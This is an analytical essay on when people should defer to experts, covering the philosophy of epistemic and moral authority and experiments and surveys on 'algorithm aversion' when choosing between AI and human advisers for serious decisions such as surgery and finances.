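Experiments in which participants say how much evidence a person needs have produced a different result. In *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, Pinillos revisits one in which a student checks an essay for typing errors. Participants said how many times he had to proofread it before he would know that it had none. The typical answer was two when errors hardly mattered and five when a single error would keep him from getting an important grade. Rose and colleagues doubt that this has much to do with knowledge. They cite work by Wesley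 Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer, who found the same effect when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". Participants may simply have been saying how careful the student ought to be.

Porter and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, asked both kinds of question in 17 populations across 11 countries. They found that stakes had no effect when the evidence was fixed, but did have an effect when participants said how much evidence someone would need. They conclude that people don't follow their own beliefs about when to credit someone with knowledge.

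Pinillos has another explanation for why the bank stories fail to produce an effect. He thinks philosophers reading the high-stakes version automatically infer that Bob shouldn't assume the bank will be open, while other readers don't. He therefore added a sentence saying whether it was appropriate for Bob and his wife to assume this, given the stakes and Bob's evidence. With that sentence added, 35 of 49 people credited Bob with knowledge when the stakes were low, and 5 of 40 did when they were high. The difference is very large, but telling readers that Bob's evidence doesn't entitle him to assume the bank will be open comes close to telling them that he doesn't know it will be.

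The best evidence that stakes matter comes from asking people whether they would take back a claim to know something. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, repeated an experiment by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou in which participants imagine telling a colleague, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow," and then getting a call from their partner. After a call about dinner and watering the plants, 7 per cent withdrew the claim. After a call explaining that a missed deposit would be a disaster, 53 per cent withdrew it. After hearing that another branch no longer opened on Saturdays, 95 per cent did. In a second experiment, Shurakov let participants choose whether to claim knowledge and tested only those who did. Of these, 43 per cent withdrew the claim when the stakes rose.

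This effect is too large to dismiss, but its cause isn't clear. The high-stakes call makes participants imagine finding the bank closed, but the call about dinner doesn't. In the stories Rose and colleagues used, Bob's wife raises that possibility in both versions, and the difference almost disappears. People may also refuse to "stand by" a claim because they don't want to vouch for it, even if they think it counts as knowledge.

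Nobody in these experiments stood to lose anything, and none of the evidence came from an expert, but the results may still apply to patients. As the stakes rise, people want more checking and become less willing to vouch for their own statements, but they judge other people's evidence much as before. A patient who reacts this way would question her surgeon more closely about a major operation than a minor one, without thinking him any less likely to be right.

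### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that when a patient accepts her surgeon's opinion, his belief should replace her own reasons. She calls this pre-emption, an idea she took from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. As McMyler explains, Raz thought that a practical authority settles for us the question of what to do. For example, two neighbours who submit a dispute to an arbitrator and then reopen it as soon as one of them dislikes the ruling haven't really accepted his authority.

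The main argument for pre-emption is still that the surgeon has the better track record. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) quotes Raz's stronger claim that the patient can do as well as the surgeon only by letting his judgement replace hers altogether.

That claim is too strong, because a patient who can tell her surgeon's good advice from his bad does better still by occasionally overruling him. Suppose he is right 85 per cent of the time, she is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Then the share of his bad advice that she rejects has to be more than 2.4 times the share of his good advice that she rejects. If she rejects a fifth of his good advice, for example, she has to reject about half of his bad advice. Most patients probably couldn't do this, but a patient who knows something important that her surgeon doesn't might.

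Jäger illustrates the difficulty with a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who was once a trainee pilot. After careful calculations, Bocheński planned to cross one point on his route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may not have known what his pupil had taken into account. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend pre-emption, think we can assume that an authority has already considered a layperson's reasons. A patient can at least make this more likely by telling her surgeon her reasons.

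Her own reasons are useful even when she and the surgeon agree. If both independently favour surgery, it is the right choice 93 per cent of the time, but when they disagree, he is right only 71 per cent of the time. If she discarded her own reasons, she would put his chance of being right at 85 per cent in both cases. She would follow him either way, so this does no harm if she has to decide on the spot. But she could no longer tell when a second opinion was most worth having, which matters more as the stakes rise.

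Jennifer Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should never believe pre-emptively, because doing so would commit a patient to believing even outrageous claims. Someone who grew up among white supremacists would choose authorities who shared their views, and would have no way to notice the error. Lackey later raised a further problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. Forrai's *Episztemikus tekintély* mentions her example of doctors who touched female patients improperly. A woman who suspects that an examination has no medical purpose may have only her own sense of what is happening to go on, and pre-emption would require her to set it aside.

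Zagzebski replies that if a doctor whose advice used to be sensible tells his patient to take 4,000 pills a day, she should stop treating him as an authority. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, also thinks that laypeople can resist outrageous judgements by experts. According to Jäger's summary, Grundmann would let them check whether other authorities disagree, whether the expert has made a logical mistake, and whether the claim conflicts with findings in another discipline. Jäger answers that all of these checks could fail in a thoroughly corrupt society. The patient who refuses 4,000 pills is also using her own idea of how much medicine a body can take, so she can't have discarded her own reasons completely.

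Zagzebski allows for this to some extent, saying that replacing one's reasons doesn't require ignoring them. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she adds that the only test of any belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything else in one's mind. This seems to let patients treat their own reasons as a warning, and if so, the two sides are closer than they appear. Hexsel defends a version of pre-emption that permits disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases, and argues that it doesn't leave people defenseless against predatory experts.

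Even an unreliable warning can be useful. Suppose that one surgeon in a hundred is so corrupt or confused that his advice is always wrong, and that a patient would sense something amiss with 80 per cent of these surgeons and 2 per cent of the rest. If she has that feeling about her own surgeon, the chance that he is one of the bad ones rises from 1 per cent to 29 per cent. This is above the 18 per cent at which, by the earlier calculation, she should stop relying on him. She would usually do better still to find another surgeon.

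None of these figures depends on the stakes, which affect only how much trouble she should take. Jäger remarks that if your life depends on having the right view, you will choose your authorities more carefully, which is very different from doing without them.

### Moral questions

People don't think less of a patient for deferring to her surgeon about her spine, but deferring to someone about right and wrong seems odder. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines a woman called Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

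Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out what it implies about wearing leather or eating eggs. Hills argues that acting well means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. That takes understanding, which people rarely get from being told the answer. So Eleanor should treat what her friend says as advice and think the matter through for herself.

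In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath separates deference about the facts behind a moral question from deference about the moral question itself. Parents deciding whether to withdraw a baby's life support can rely on the doctors for the chances of survival. If they also relied on the doctors to tell them whether continuing would be wrong, that would be pure moral deference. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath pointed out that we can check a weather forecaster against the weather but have no comparable way to check someone's moral judgements. Track records, which Goldman hoped novices could use to judge experts, are therefore not much help with moral questions.

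David Enoch's reply in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) focuses on the people who would suffer from a mistake. He imagines having supported several of his country's wars and later deciding that they were unjust, while a friend had opposed them from the beginning. Now another war is coming, and it seems justified to him. If he relies on his own judgement, he runs a greater risk of helping to wrong many people than if he defers to his friend. He ought to reduce that risk if he can do so without a comparable sacrifice, so he ought to defer. Enoch agrees that something is lost when a person acts without moral understanding, but he doesn't think that avoiding this loss justifies exposing others to a greater risk of being wronged.

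This argument gets stronger as the stakes rise, unless the value of acting from one's own understanding rises just as fast. Hills's supporters could say that it does. A juror who convicts a man of murder on another juror's say-so seems to do something worse than Eleanor does when she gives up meat. But the defendant gains nothing from the juror's understanding unless it makes the verdict more likely to be correct. If the other juror is the better judge, an innocent defendant would want the first juror to defer.

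McGrath's point is harder for Enoch to answer, because he needs some way to tell that his friend is the better judge. His evidence is that he later came to agree with the friend about the earlier wars, but that may be because the friend is persuasive. Perhaps he also learned more facts, such as how many civilians had died. In that case, the friend may have been better at predicting wars than at judging them.

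People can more easily recognise the conditions in which they judge badly. Someone who knows he is less fair when he is angry, or when his own money is involved, has good reason to defer at those times to almost any sensible person who is calm and has no stake in the matter. People don't seem inclined to do this, since participants in Grossmann and colleagues' survey seldom chose advice in situations involving conflicts of interest.

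### Choices that change the person choosing

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices whose outcomes people can't properly imagine beforehand and which change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. She also imagines a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they can't explain what it is like, and they are judging it as vampires, whose desires differ from yours.

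Paul argues that people normally choose by comparing what each outcome would be like for them. A person can't do that with an experience unlike any she has had, such as becoming a parent, especially if it will change the preferences she would use to judge it. So she can't choose rationally in the normal way. She could rely on what parents tell psychologists, but she may not resemble the average parent. Paul also thinks that someone who had a child only because the statistics favoured it would be leaving her own point of view out of one of the most personal decisions of her life. Paul suggests that people in this position ask instead whether they want to find out what the new life would be like.

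In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Elizabeth Harman argues that a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on testimony from mothers, because she can learn how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. This is surely right about some experiences. Someone who has never had a kidney stone can learn from people who have had one that it is worth a lot of trouble to avoid.

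In an earlier article on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning (2009), Harman herself warned that people's testimony that they are glad of a choice doesn't show that it was the right one, because people become attached to the lives they have. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who had a certain operation are glad they had it, and the same proportion of those who refused it are glad they refused. A patient who speaks only to the first group will think the choice is obvious, although the two sets of reports together favour neither option.

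Paul's argument is also a weaker reason to decide alone than it first appears. If a deaf woman can't tell what life with a cochlear implant would be like, her own guess is poor evidence. Suppose she would choose well only half the time, and a counsellor who has followed hundreds of patients would choose well for her 60 per cent of the time. Then the fact that she can't imagine the result is a reason to listen to the counsellor. If nobody could choose well more than half the time, she would lose nothing by choosing for herself, however high the stakes.

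### Facts and values, oneself and others

The woman with the bad back needs to know whether her vertebrae are causing the pain. That is a factual question, and she will suffer if the answer is wrong. She should accept her surgeon's answer unless she has evidence that he is unreliable, and if a lot is at stake, she should probably ask another surgeon as well. If she understands all this and overrules him anyway because she wants to decide for herself, she isn't necessarily being irrational. She is giving up some chance of recovery for something else she values, and the choice mainly affects her.

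A father who rejects a doctor's diagnosis of his daughter's illness risks her health rather than his own. If overruling the doctor means losing 15 per cent of what is at stake, nearly all of that loss falls on the child, who gets nothing from her father's sense of control. The case for deferring is strongest on factual questions like this one, where someone else bears the risk, and it gets stronger as the stakes rise.

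Whether relief from pain would be worth months of recovery depends on what the woman with back pain values. Former patients can correct her ideas about the recovery, but she will usually weigh it against the pain better than her surgeon can. Suppose she would get this right 85 per cent of the time and he would get it right 70 per cent of the time. By deferring to him, she would then lose an average of 15 per cent of the stakes. She would lose more the more serious the operation was, so high stakes do justify keeping the decision in this case.

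Decisions about values are hardest when other people bear the risk. A daughter deciding about surgery for her unconscious father needs to work out what he would have wanted. Her brother may know that best, and the surgeon is unlikely to. A minister deciding whether to support a war can't rely on what one person would want. If he has good evidence that someone else judges such questions better than he does, he should defer to them, and more readily if he stands to gain from the war. Otherwise, he has to decide for himself, after seeking advice from people who disagree with him and from those the war would harm.

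## Choosing between an AI and a human expert

Suppose the woman with back pain could also consult an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for her surgeon and 70 per cent for her. With £100,000 at stake, following the surgeon instead of the AI would cost her £5,000 on average, and deciding alone would cost her £20,000. A researcher might count either choice as reluctance to rely on AI, but a patient who chooses the surgeon is still letting an expert decide. Evidence that people prefer human experts to AI therefore doesn't show that they want to make serious decisions themselves.

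Researchers call this preference "algorithm aversion", but they disagree about what the term covers. Some use it only for choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's while knowing the algorithm is at least as accurate. Others use it for any dislike of algorithms, which is sensible if the algorithm is worse than a person. "Algorithm" can also mean anything from a simple formula to a chatbot. Most experiments on high stakes either predate today's AI systems or describe simpler systems to participants.

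### Brain scans and cooking recipes

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that people most often have in mind when they say that high stakes make people less willing to use algorithms. In November 2020, 143 students at a German university imagined running a business that offered a service. Each student chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out the service, knowing that the algorithm succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent.

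Each student saw only one of six services and rated how serious it was before choosing between the algorithm and the experts. The student then drew a card from a pack of ten to determine whether the service succeeded, and earned €4 if it did. Seven of the cards paid out for students who had chosen the algorithm and six for those who had chosen the experts, so choosing the experts cost a student 40 cents on average, whatever the service was.

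| Service | Average gravity (0 to 10) | Students who chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

Filiz and colleagues classed the scenarios involving scans, driving and criminal files as serious, and the rest as trivial. In the serious scenarios, 50.7 per cent of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8 per cent in the trivial ones. If seriousness made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 70 experiments. The researchers had expected more students to choose the algorithm in the serious scenarios, because they thought people would concentrate harder on the odds when a mistake could kill someone.

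The services differed in subject as well as seriousness, so the experiment can't show that seriousness caused the gap. A student may distrust driverless cars, or think a computer shouldn't judge criminals, whatever the stakes. Oddly, students also rated choosing recipes as nearly as serious as driving passengers, perhaps because they were worrying about allergies or their imaginary business. The researchers still put recipes in the trivial group.

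The recipe result fits the researchers' conclusion quite well. Recipes ranked fourth of the six services for gravity, and the share of students who trusted the algorithm with them also fell between the shares for the graver and the lighter services. Across all the students, the chance of choosing the algorithm fell by 3.9 percentage points for each extra point of gravity, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 7.3. To check whether familiarity mattered, the researchers compared driving, recipes and weather with the three less familiar services, and found almost no difference. But only 22 to 25 students saw each service, so the figure for any one service is very uncertain.

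### A decision that could ruin a company

Critics raised the problem of differing subjects at two conferences and in a review of the article. The researchers accepted the criticism and, for *When it really matters* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024), designed an experiment in which only the consequences changed. In it, 150 students imagined working for a large company that needed outside help with a complicated decision. They could follow a management consultant, who was right 60 per cent of the time, or a specialised computer program, which was right 70 per cent. Half read that the decision would hardly affect the company's profits, and the other half read that a mistake could destroy the company.

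When little depended on the decision, 17.3 per cent of students chose the consultant, compared with 30.7 per cent when the company's survival depended on it (p = 0.056). This rise of 13 percentage points is in the direction the researchers predicted, but with samples of this size the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 27 points.

Filiz and colleagues rely partly on a much clearer result among the 99 business students, 11.5 per cent of whom chose the consultant when little was at stake and 36.2 per cent when a lot was (p = 0.008). They suggest that business students were more familiar with such decisions. Subtracting these students from the totals leaves 51 others, of whom 7 of 23 (30 per cent) chose the consultant when little was at stake and 6 of 28 (21 per cent) when a lot was. These groups are far too small to show that the other students reacted in the opposite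 way, but their results make it risky to rely on the business students alone.

The researchers call their finding the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people make the worse choice more often when it matters most. In these experiments, most students chose the program whether the stakes were high or low, and the harm was modest. Given how many chose each adviser, the company's average chance of a successful decision was 68.3 per cent when little was at stake and 66.9 per cent when its survival was at stake. That gap of 1.4 points is still worth closing when a bad decision could bankrupt the company.

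### Whose stakes were they?

Both experiments raised the described stakes without changing the personal stakes. A student who chose the human expert gave up 40 cents on average, whether the task was assessing criminal files or forecasting the weather. The size of that loss could matter a great deal. Suppose she is uneasy about letting a machine assess criminal cases and would give up 50 cents to avoid it, but would give up only 10 cents to avoid a machine's weather forecast. She will choose the expert for the criminal files and the algorithm for the weather. If a success had paid €400, choosing the expert would have cost her €40, and she would have chosen the algorithm for both.

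Experiments of this kind may therefore exaggerate how much algorithm aversion grows with the stakes, because they describe a more serious situation while participants still lose only a few cents by acting on their unease. They could also understate this growth, if people become much more uneasy when the scan is of their own brain. A real patient has more to lose by acting on unease but may also feel more of it, and neither experiment shows which effect would be larger.

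A student who cared about the imaginary patients should have chosen the algorithm, because out of 100 scans it would fail on 30 and the doctors on 40. Concern for the patients therefore doesn't by itself explain why students chose the expert. A student might have doubted the stated success rates, but cards determined her own payment, and she had no good reason to doubt those.

*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) came closer to personal stakes by letting people lose money they had earned. The 200 students in the experiment each did 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note for it and then faced an investment that could lose them €3. The rest received €2 and faced an investment that could gain them €3, so everyone would go home with either €5 or €2. Both groups chose between a robo-adviser (an automated investment service), which gave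 a 70 per cent chance of €5, and a human expert, who gave a 60 per cent chance.

Among the students who might lose money, 23 per cent chose the human expert, compared with 9 per cent of those who might gain it (p = 0.007). Bizer and colleagues had hoped that fear of a loss would lead people to choose the better adviser, but it seems to have had the opposite effect. They read this as further evidence that aversion grows with the severity of the consequences, since losing €3 feels worse than failing to gain €3.

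The personal stakes were again identical, with a €3 difference between the good and bad outcomes for everybody, so this result is about how people see the outcomes. Still, serious decisions usually look like threats of loss. A woman who thinks of surgery as a way to avoid ending up in a wheelchair may be more inclined to want a human surgeon's opinion than one who thinks of it as a way to get back to tennis. Bizer and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Yongling Lin and others, in which the difference between gains and losses affected trust in a human's recommendations but not in a computer's.

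All three experiments took place in the same laboratory in Wolfsburg, with students in their early twenties, and the two from 2024 ran during the same fortnight. Their results are consistent, but an experiment by another research group, with older participants and more money, would add much more evidence than a fourth one in Wolfsburg.

### Evidence from elsewhere

Researchers outside Wolfsburg have found a less consistent pattern. According to Filiz and colleagues, Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) used imagined scenarios to show that people's distrust of algorithms varies by task. In their experiments, as in most, the stakes changed along with the task. Laetitia Renier, Marianne Schmid Mast and Anely Bekbergenova held more constant by describing an algorithm's mistake, such as wrongly denying someone a job contract or a loan, and varying how much it harmed that person.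 The amount of harm had no effect on algorithm aversion. Filiz and colleagues point out that the algorithm in these studies wasn't clearly the better option and that participants earned nothing for choosing well, so preferring the human wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Investors with real money at stake may not mind who manages it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) describes an experiment by Maximilian Germann and Christoph Merkle in which participants' pay depended on their choices. The participants had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as their financial intermediary and chose mainly by returns. This may be because returns are easy to compare, whereas a patient with a spinal problem can't look up how she would have fared if someone else had decided her treatment.

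*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people, is the broadest comparison of serious and minor tasks. It measures aversion as the average response to an AI minus the average response to a human, in standard deviations. The overall figure was −0.21, which is small. A randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56 per cent of the time.

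*Descriptive Statistics*, which gives the detailed results, reports an average of −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for the rest. Aversion was therefore somewhat stronger when more was at stake, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). It also comes mostly from comparing different experiments, so the problem of differing subjects applies here too. People were about as averse to AI in healthcare (−0.19) as in entertainment and lifestyle (−0.18), which is hard to explain if high stakes cause the aversion. Aversion was much stronger in law and public safety (−0.45).

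*Descriptive Statistics* also found that aversion to AI depended on the human alternative. It averaged −0.27 when the alternative was an expert and 0.01, or no aversion, when it was someone without expertise. People seem to turn down AI because a human expert is available, and we can't infer that they would turn it down in order to rely on themselves. Aversion also depended on how much the AI did by itself. It averaged −0.28 for systems with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for systems with limited autonomy, a difference far too large to be chance. A patient who reacts like this may be happy to hear an AI's reading of her scan as long as the AI doesn't decide her treatment.

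### People who understand statistics

In *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries, Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues tested a version of the idea that people distrust algorithms on serious matters because they don't understand them. Participants read about algorithms that made either minor or important decisions. Safety News' *Hey Siri, choose my medical expert* gives restaurant recommendations and music selection as examples of minor decisions, and health and employment as examples of important ones.

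People with greater statistical literacy trusted the algorithms more when the stakes were low and less when the stakes were high. Teaching people statistics might therefore make them more willing to let an algorithm pick a restaurant and less willing to let it pick their doctor, though the correlation doesn't prove this. Explaining how an algorithm worked did not by itself change how much people trusted it.

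The statistically literate participants may have been right. Someone who knows how these systems work also knows that one can be accurate on average but inaccurate for people unlike those in its data, and she will care more about that when her health depends on it. Whether she should then prefer a doctor depends on how well the doctor does with people like her, which she can't work out from statistical literacy alone. The participants rated their trust in an algorithm, so the study doesn't show that they would have trusted a human more.

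### Less forgiveness for machines

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 article by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* summarises experiments in which people forecast how well applicants to a business school would do. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, they preferred to rely on a human forecaster, even though this made their forecasts worse. Even some who had seen the algorithm beat the human became less willing to use it.

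This finding concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm fail. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) complain in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers cite it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general. In their own experiments, people started out preferring an algorithm's judgement to a person's. The two findings are compatible, because a person can begin by trusting a machine more than a human and then lose that trust faster when it makes a mistake.

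Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later suggested a reason. According to Antoniou, they argue that people mind the first bit of error a lot and each further bit less, so a small mistake bothers them almost as much as a large one. Suppose a patient wants to know how many weeks she will need off work, and her annoyance at a wrong answer grows with the square root of the error. An algorithm is always 4 weeks off, while a surgeon is exactly right half the time and 10 weeks off the other half, for an average error of 5 weeks. Her annoyance is √4, or 2, with the algorithm, and averages half of √10, or about 1.6, with the surgeon. She therefore prefers the surgeon, even though he is less accurate on average, because he has some chance of being exactly right.

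This can't explain the choices in Wolfsburg, where a service or a decision either succeeded or failed, so there were no small mistakes to resent. The students also hadn't seen the algorithm fail, but had only read that it would fail 30 per cent of the time. And if people did resent a machine's mistakes more as the harm grew, Renier and colleagues should have found that effect, since they varied the severity of the harm.

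### Being treated as an average case

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge propose that patients resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite their work as evidence that people prefer not to use algorithms for medical decisions. They also cite research in which people preferred doctors who did not consult an algorithm. This preference is harder to explain in the same way, because a doctor who consults an algorithm can still consider what is unique about the patient.

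The worry is reasonable for some patients. Suppose an AI is right about 95 per cent of routine back problems and 70 per cent of unusual ones, and the surgeon is right about 85 per cent of both. If a fifth of back problems are unusual, the AI is right 90 per cent of the time overall. A patient with a routine problem gains 10 percentage points by following the AI, and one with an unusual problem loses 15. If u is the probability that her problem is unusual, she should prefer the surgeon when

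0.15u > 0.10(1 − u), which is the same as u > 0.4.

A typical patient's probability is only 0.2, so most patients should follow the AI. But if most of them feel that their case is unusual, most will make the wrong choice.

The 0.4 doesn't depend on the stakes. To explain why people would avoid AI more in serious cases, we would also have to assume that people feel more unusual when they are seriously ill. That is plausible, because someone who has thought about her illness every day for two years knows many details about it, any of which might seem to matter. The meta-analysis only weakly supports the uniqueness explanation as a whole. Aversion averaged −0.13 when the AI took account of people's uniqueness and −0.24 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

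### Decisions about right and wrong

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) that people object to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Bigman and Gray think this is partly because people believe machines can't fully think or feel. *Let the Machine Decide*, by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, describes a similar belief among consumers. They credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, so they expect machines to do badly at tasks that people approach with feeling.

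*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* reports an experiment in which about 600 people rated their trust in a human judge at 6.6 on average and in an algorithmic judge at 5.7. They trusted the algorithm even less when the case was emotionally complicated, but technical complications did not have this effect. This suggests that people doubt a machine's ability to understand human feelings more than its ability to handle a technically difficult case.

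Moral discomfort could explain much of what happened in the first Wolfsburg experiment. Assessing criminal files was the only service for which fewer than half the students chose the algorithm, even though they rated reading scans as more serious. A wrong verdict is an injustice in a way that a misread scan usually isn't. The decision about the company is harder to explain this way, because it has no obvious moral content. Still, a student may have thought about the employees who would lose their jobs, whereas the description of a trivial decision gave her no reason to think of them.

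If people object to AI making moral decisions, their reluctance to use it will often grow with the stakes, since many high-stakes decisions harm or wrong someone. But their reluctance should be weak when a high-stakes decision has no moral side, such as whether a woman's vertebrae are causing her pain. Worries about blame might also make people reluctant to use AI, because the people in Steffel's experiments wanted to delegate to someone who could take responsibility, and a computer program can't resign or apologise. Betrayal aversion should make people favour AI, which earns no fee from an operation, although people reacted to air bags as if those could betray them too.

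### Capability and personal attention

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), Qin and colleagues combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to explain why people avoid AI in some experiments and prefer it in others. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal attention to the individual.

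The results fit, with people preferring AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held and humans by 0.50 otherwise. If two responses were picked at random, one for the AI and one for the human, the AI's would be more favourable about 58 per cent of the time in the first kind of task, and the human's about 64 per cent of the time in the others. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives forecasting share prices as an example of a task that people readily leave to AI. It contrasts this with detecting skin cancer, for which patients often prefer a doctor even when the AI is more accurate, because they feel that medical decisions require an understanding of their circumstances.

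The tasks most relevant to a patient choosing between her surgeon and a better AI are those where people think the AI is more capable but want personal attention. Qin and colleagues report these tasks separately in their supplementary material. With eight extreme results removed, people preferred humans by 0.43 standard deviations, almost as much as when they thought the AI was less capable. If that is right, convincing a patient that an AI outperforms her surgeon will do little to make her choose it unless she also believes that it has considered her as an individual. But this figure is based on only 27 of the 406 effects, from 14 samples.

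In another analysis in the same material, thirteen coders rated how much each of 93 kinds of decision involved human emotions. When people thought the AI was more capable, they showed no clear aversion to it even for highly emotional decisions, and if anything slightly preferred it. This counts against the idea that people keep AI away from anything emotional. It is also hard to reconcile with the courtroom experiment, unless people there thought an algorithm would be a worse judge.

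Qin and colleagues didn't test the effect of stakes, but their account suggests how stakes could appear to matter even if they don't. A cancer diagnosis is both graver and more personal than a film recommendation, so an experiment that compares the two can't show which difference matters. A more revealing experiment would compare grave but impersonal decisions, such as whether a bridge will hold, with trivial but personal ones, such as how to cut someone's hair. If stakes matter more, people should want a human to check the bridge, whereas if personal attention matters more, they should let an AI check it and want a human for the haircut.

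This objection only partly applies to the 2024 experiment about the company, because both groups of students read about the same decision. The students may have felt that the decision deserved more individual attention when the company's survival depended on it, but then the higher stakes would still be causing the aversion.

### Answers from chatbots

Most of this evidence is about how people responded to imagined machines before they had used a chatbot. *Not all AI is created equal* covers 440 results published by 2023, and aversion was already shrinking in them. It averaged −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019, and −0.12 in those published from 2020. In the later studies, aversion had disappeared from judgements of how competent or accurate an AI is, but people's feelings about AI and behaviour towards it were still somewhat negative.

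Antoniou ran an online experiment in which participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some questions had objective answers and others were more a matter of opinion. Participants learned either that human economists had written the answers or that AI chatbots had, and they didn't systematically favour the economists.

Antoniou built the experiment on a model that separates two sources of aversion. A person may believe that chatbots are less able than economists, or she may dislike relying on a chatbot however able it is. In the model, she approves an answer if

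expected quality of the answer ≥ her dislike of its source.

The better someone can judge a chatbot's answer for herself, the less her beliefs about chatbots in general affect her estimate of its quality. Being able to judge the answer doesn't change how much she dislikes chatbots. So if aversion disappears when people have good information, it came from their beliefs, and if it persists, it probably comes from dislike of the source. Antoniou found neither kind of aversion in this experiment, and no sign that the two were cancelling each other out.

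The model helps to interpret the choices of the students in Wolfsburg. They knew the success rates of both advisers, so their general beliefs about algorithms should hardly have mattered, yet 39 per cent chose the human in the first experiment. If they accepted the figures, they must have disliked using an algorithm enough to accept a lower expected payment to avoid it. To explain why they chose the human more often for graver services, this dislike, like the control premium, would have to grow with the stakes. It could then outweigh the money more easily, because their own payment stayed the same.

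Nothing important depended on the chatbots' answers, and Antoniou didn't vary the stakes. Participants were also only grading answers, which takes much less trust than acting on them. Someone who thinks a chatbot's answer about inflation is as good as an economist's could still refuse to let the chatbot decide what to do with her pension.

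## How people use AI advice on serious matters

Many people now ask chatbots about serious matters such as pensions and chest pain, so researchers can compare what people say about AI with how they respond to its advice. In polls, many people say they distrust AI, but experiments have found that people follow its advice too readily. Part of this conflict arises because the percentages refer to different people and different kinds of use.

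### What people tell pollsters

Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a survey that Gallup carried out with Edward Jones, a financial services firm. Gallup questioned 5,075 American adults in March and April 2026, according to Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026). Only 3 per cent had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise at managing money, while about a quarter had that much confidence in financial advisers'. But 18 per cent of those who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI.

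These figures conflict less than they seem to, because more adults had confidence in AI than had used it. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so the 18 per cent of them who used AI were 13 or 14 per cent of all adults. More than twice as many, about 30 per cent, had at least some confidence in it. Confidence was also more common than use within generations. Roughly 20 per cent of Gen Z adults had used AI for financial guidance and 32 per cent had some confidence in it, compared with about 5 and 15 per cent of baby boomers. Kemp doesn't report users' answers separately, so some of them may have had no confidence in AI. The gap between confidence and use is much wider for human advisers, since 79 per cent of adults had at least some confidence in them but only about 24 per cent had consulted one.

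Estimates of how many people use AI for financial advice vary widely. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* gives its figure in the title, whereas FINRA's *Financial Professional or Artificial Intelligence?* reported a few years ago that very few consumers knowingly turned to AI about their finances. Others may have used it without realising. Among people who sought guidance, 73 per cent had done their own internet research, and search engines now often answer with a summary written by AI. Someone who reads such a summary about mortgages could reasonably tell a pollster that she looked it up online. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of AI-powered search results had risen from 7 per cent of adults in 2024 to 15 per cent.

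The Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 42 per cent of 1,007 adults surveyed in January were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52 per cent in 2024. But it also reports that 51 per cent had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a medical professional.

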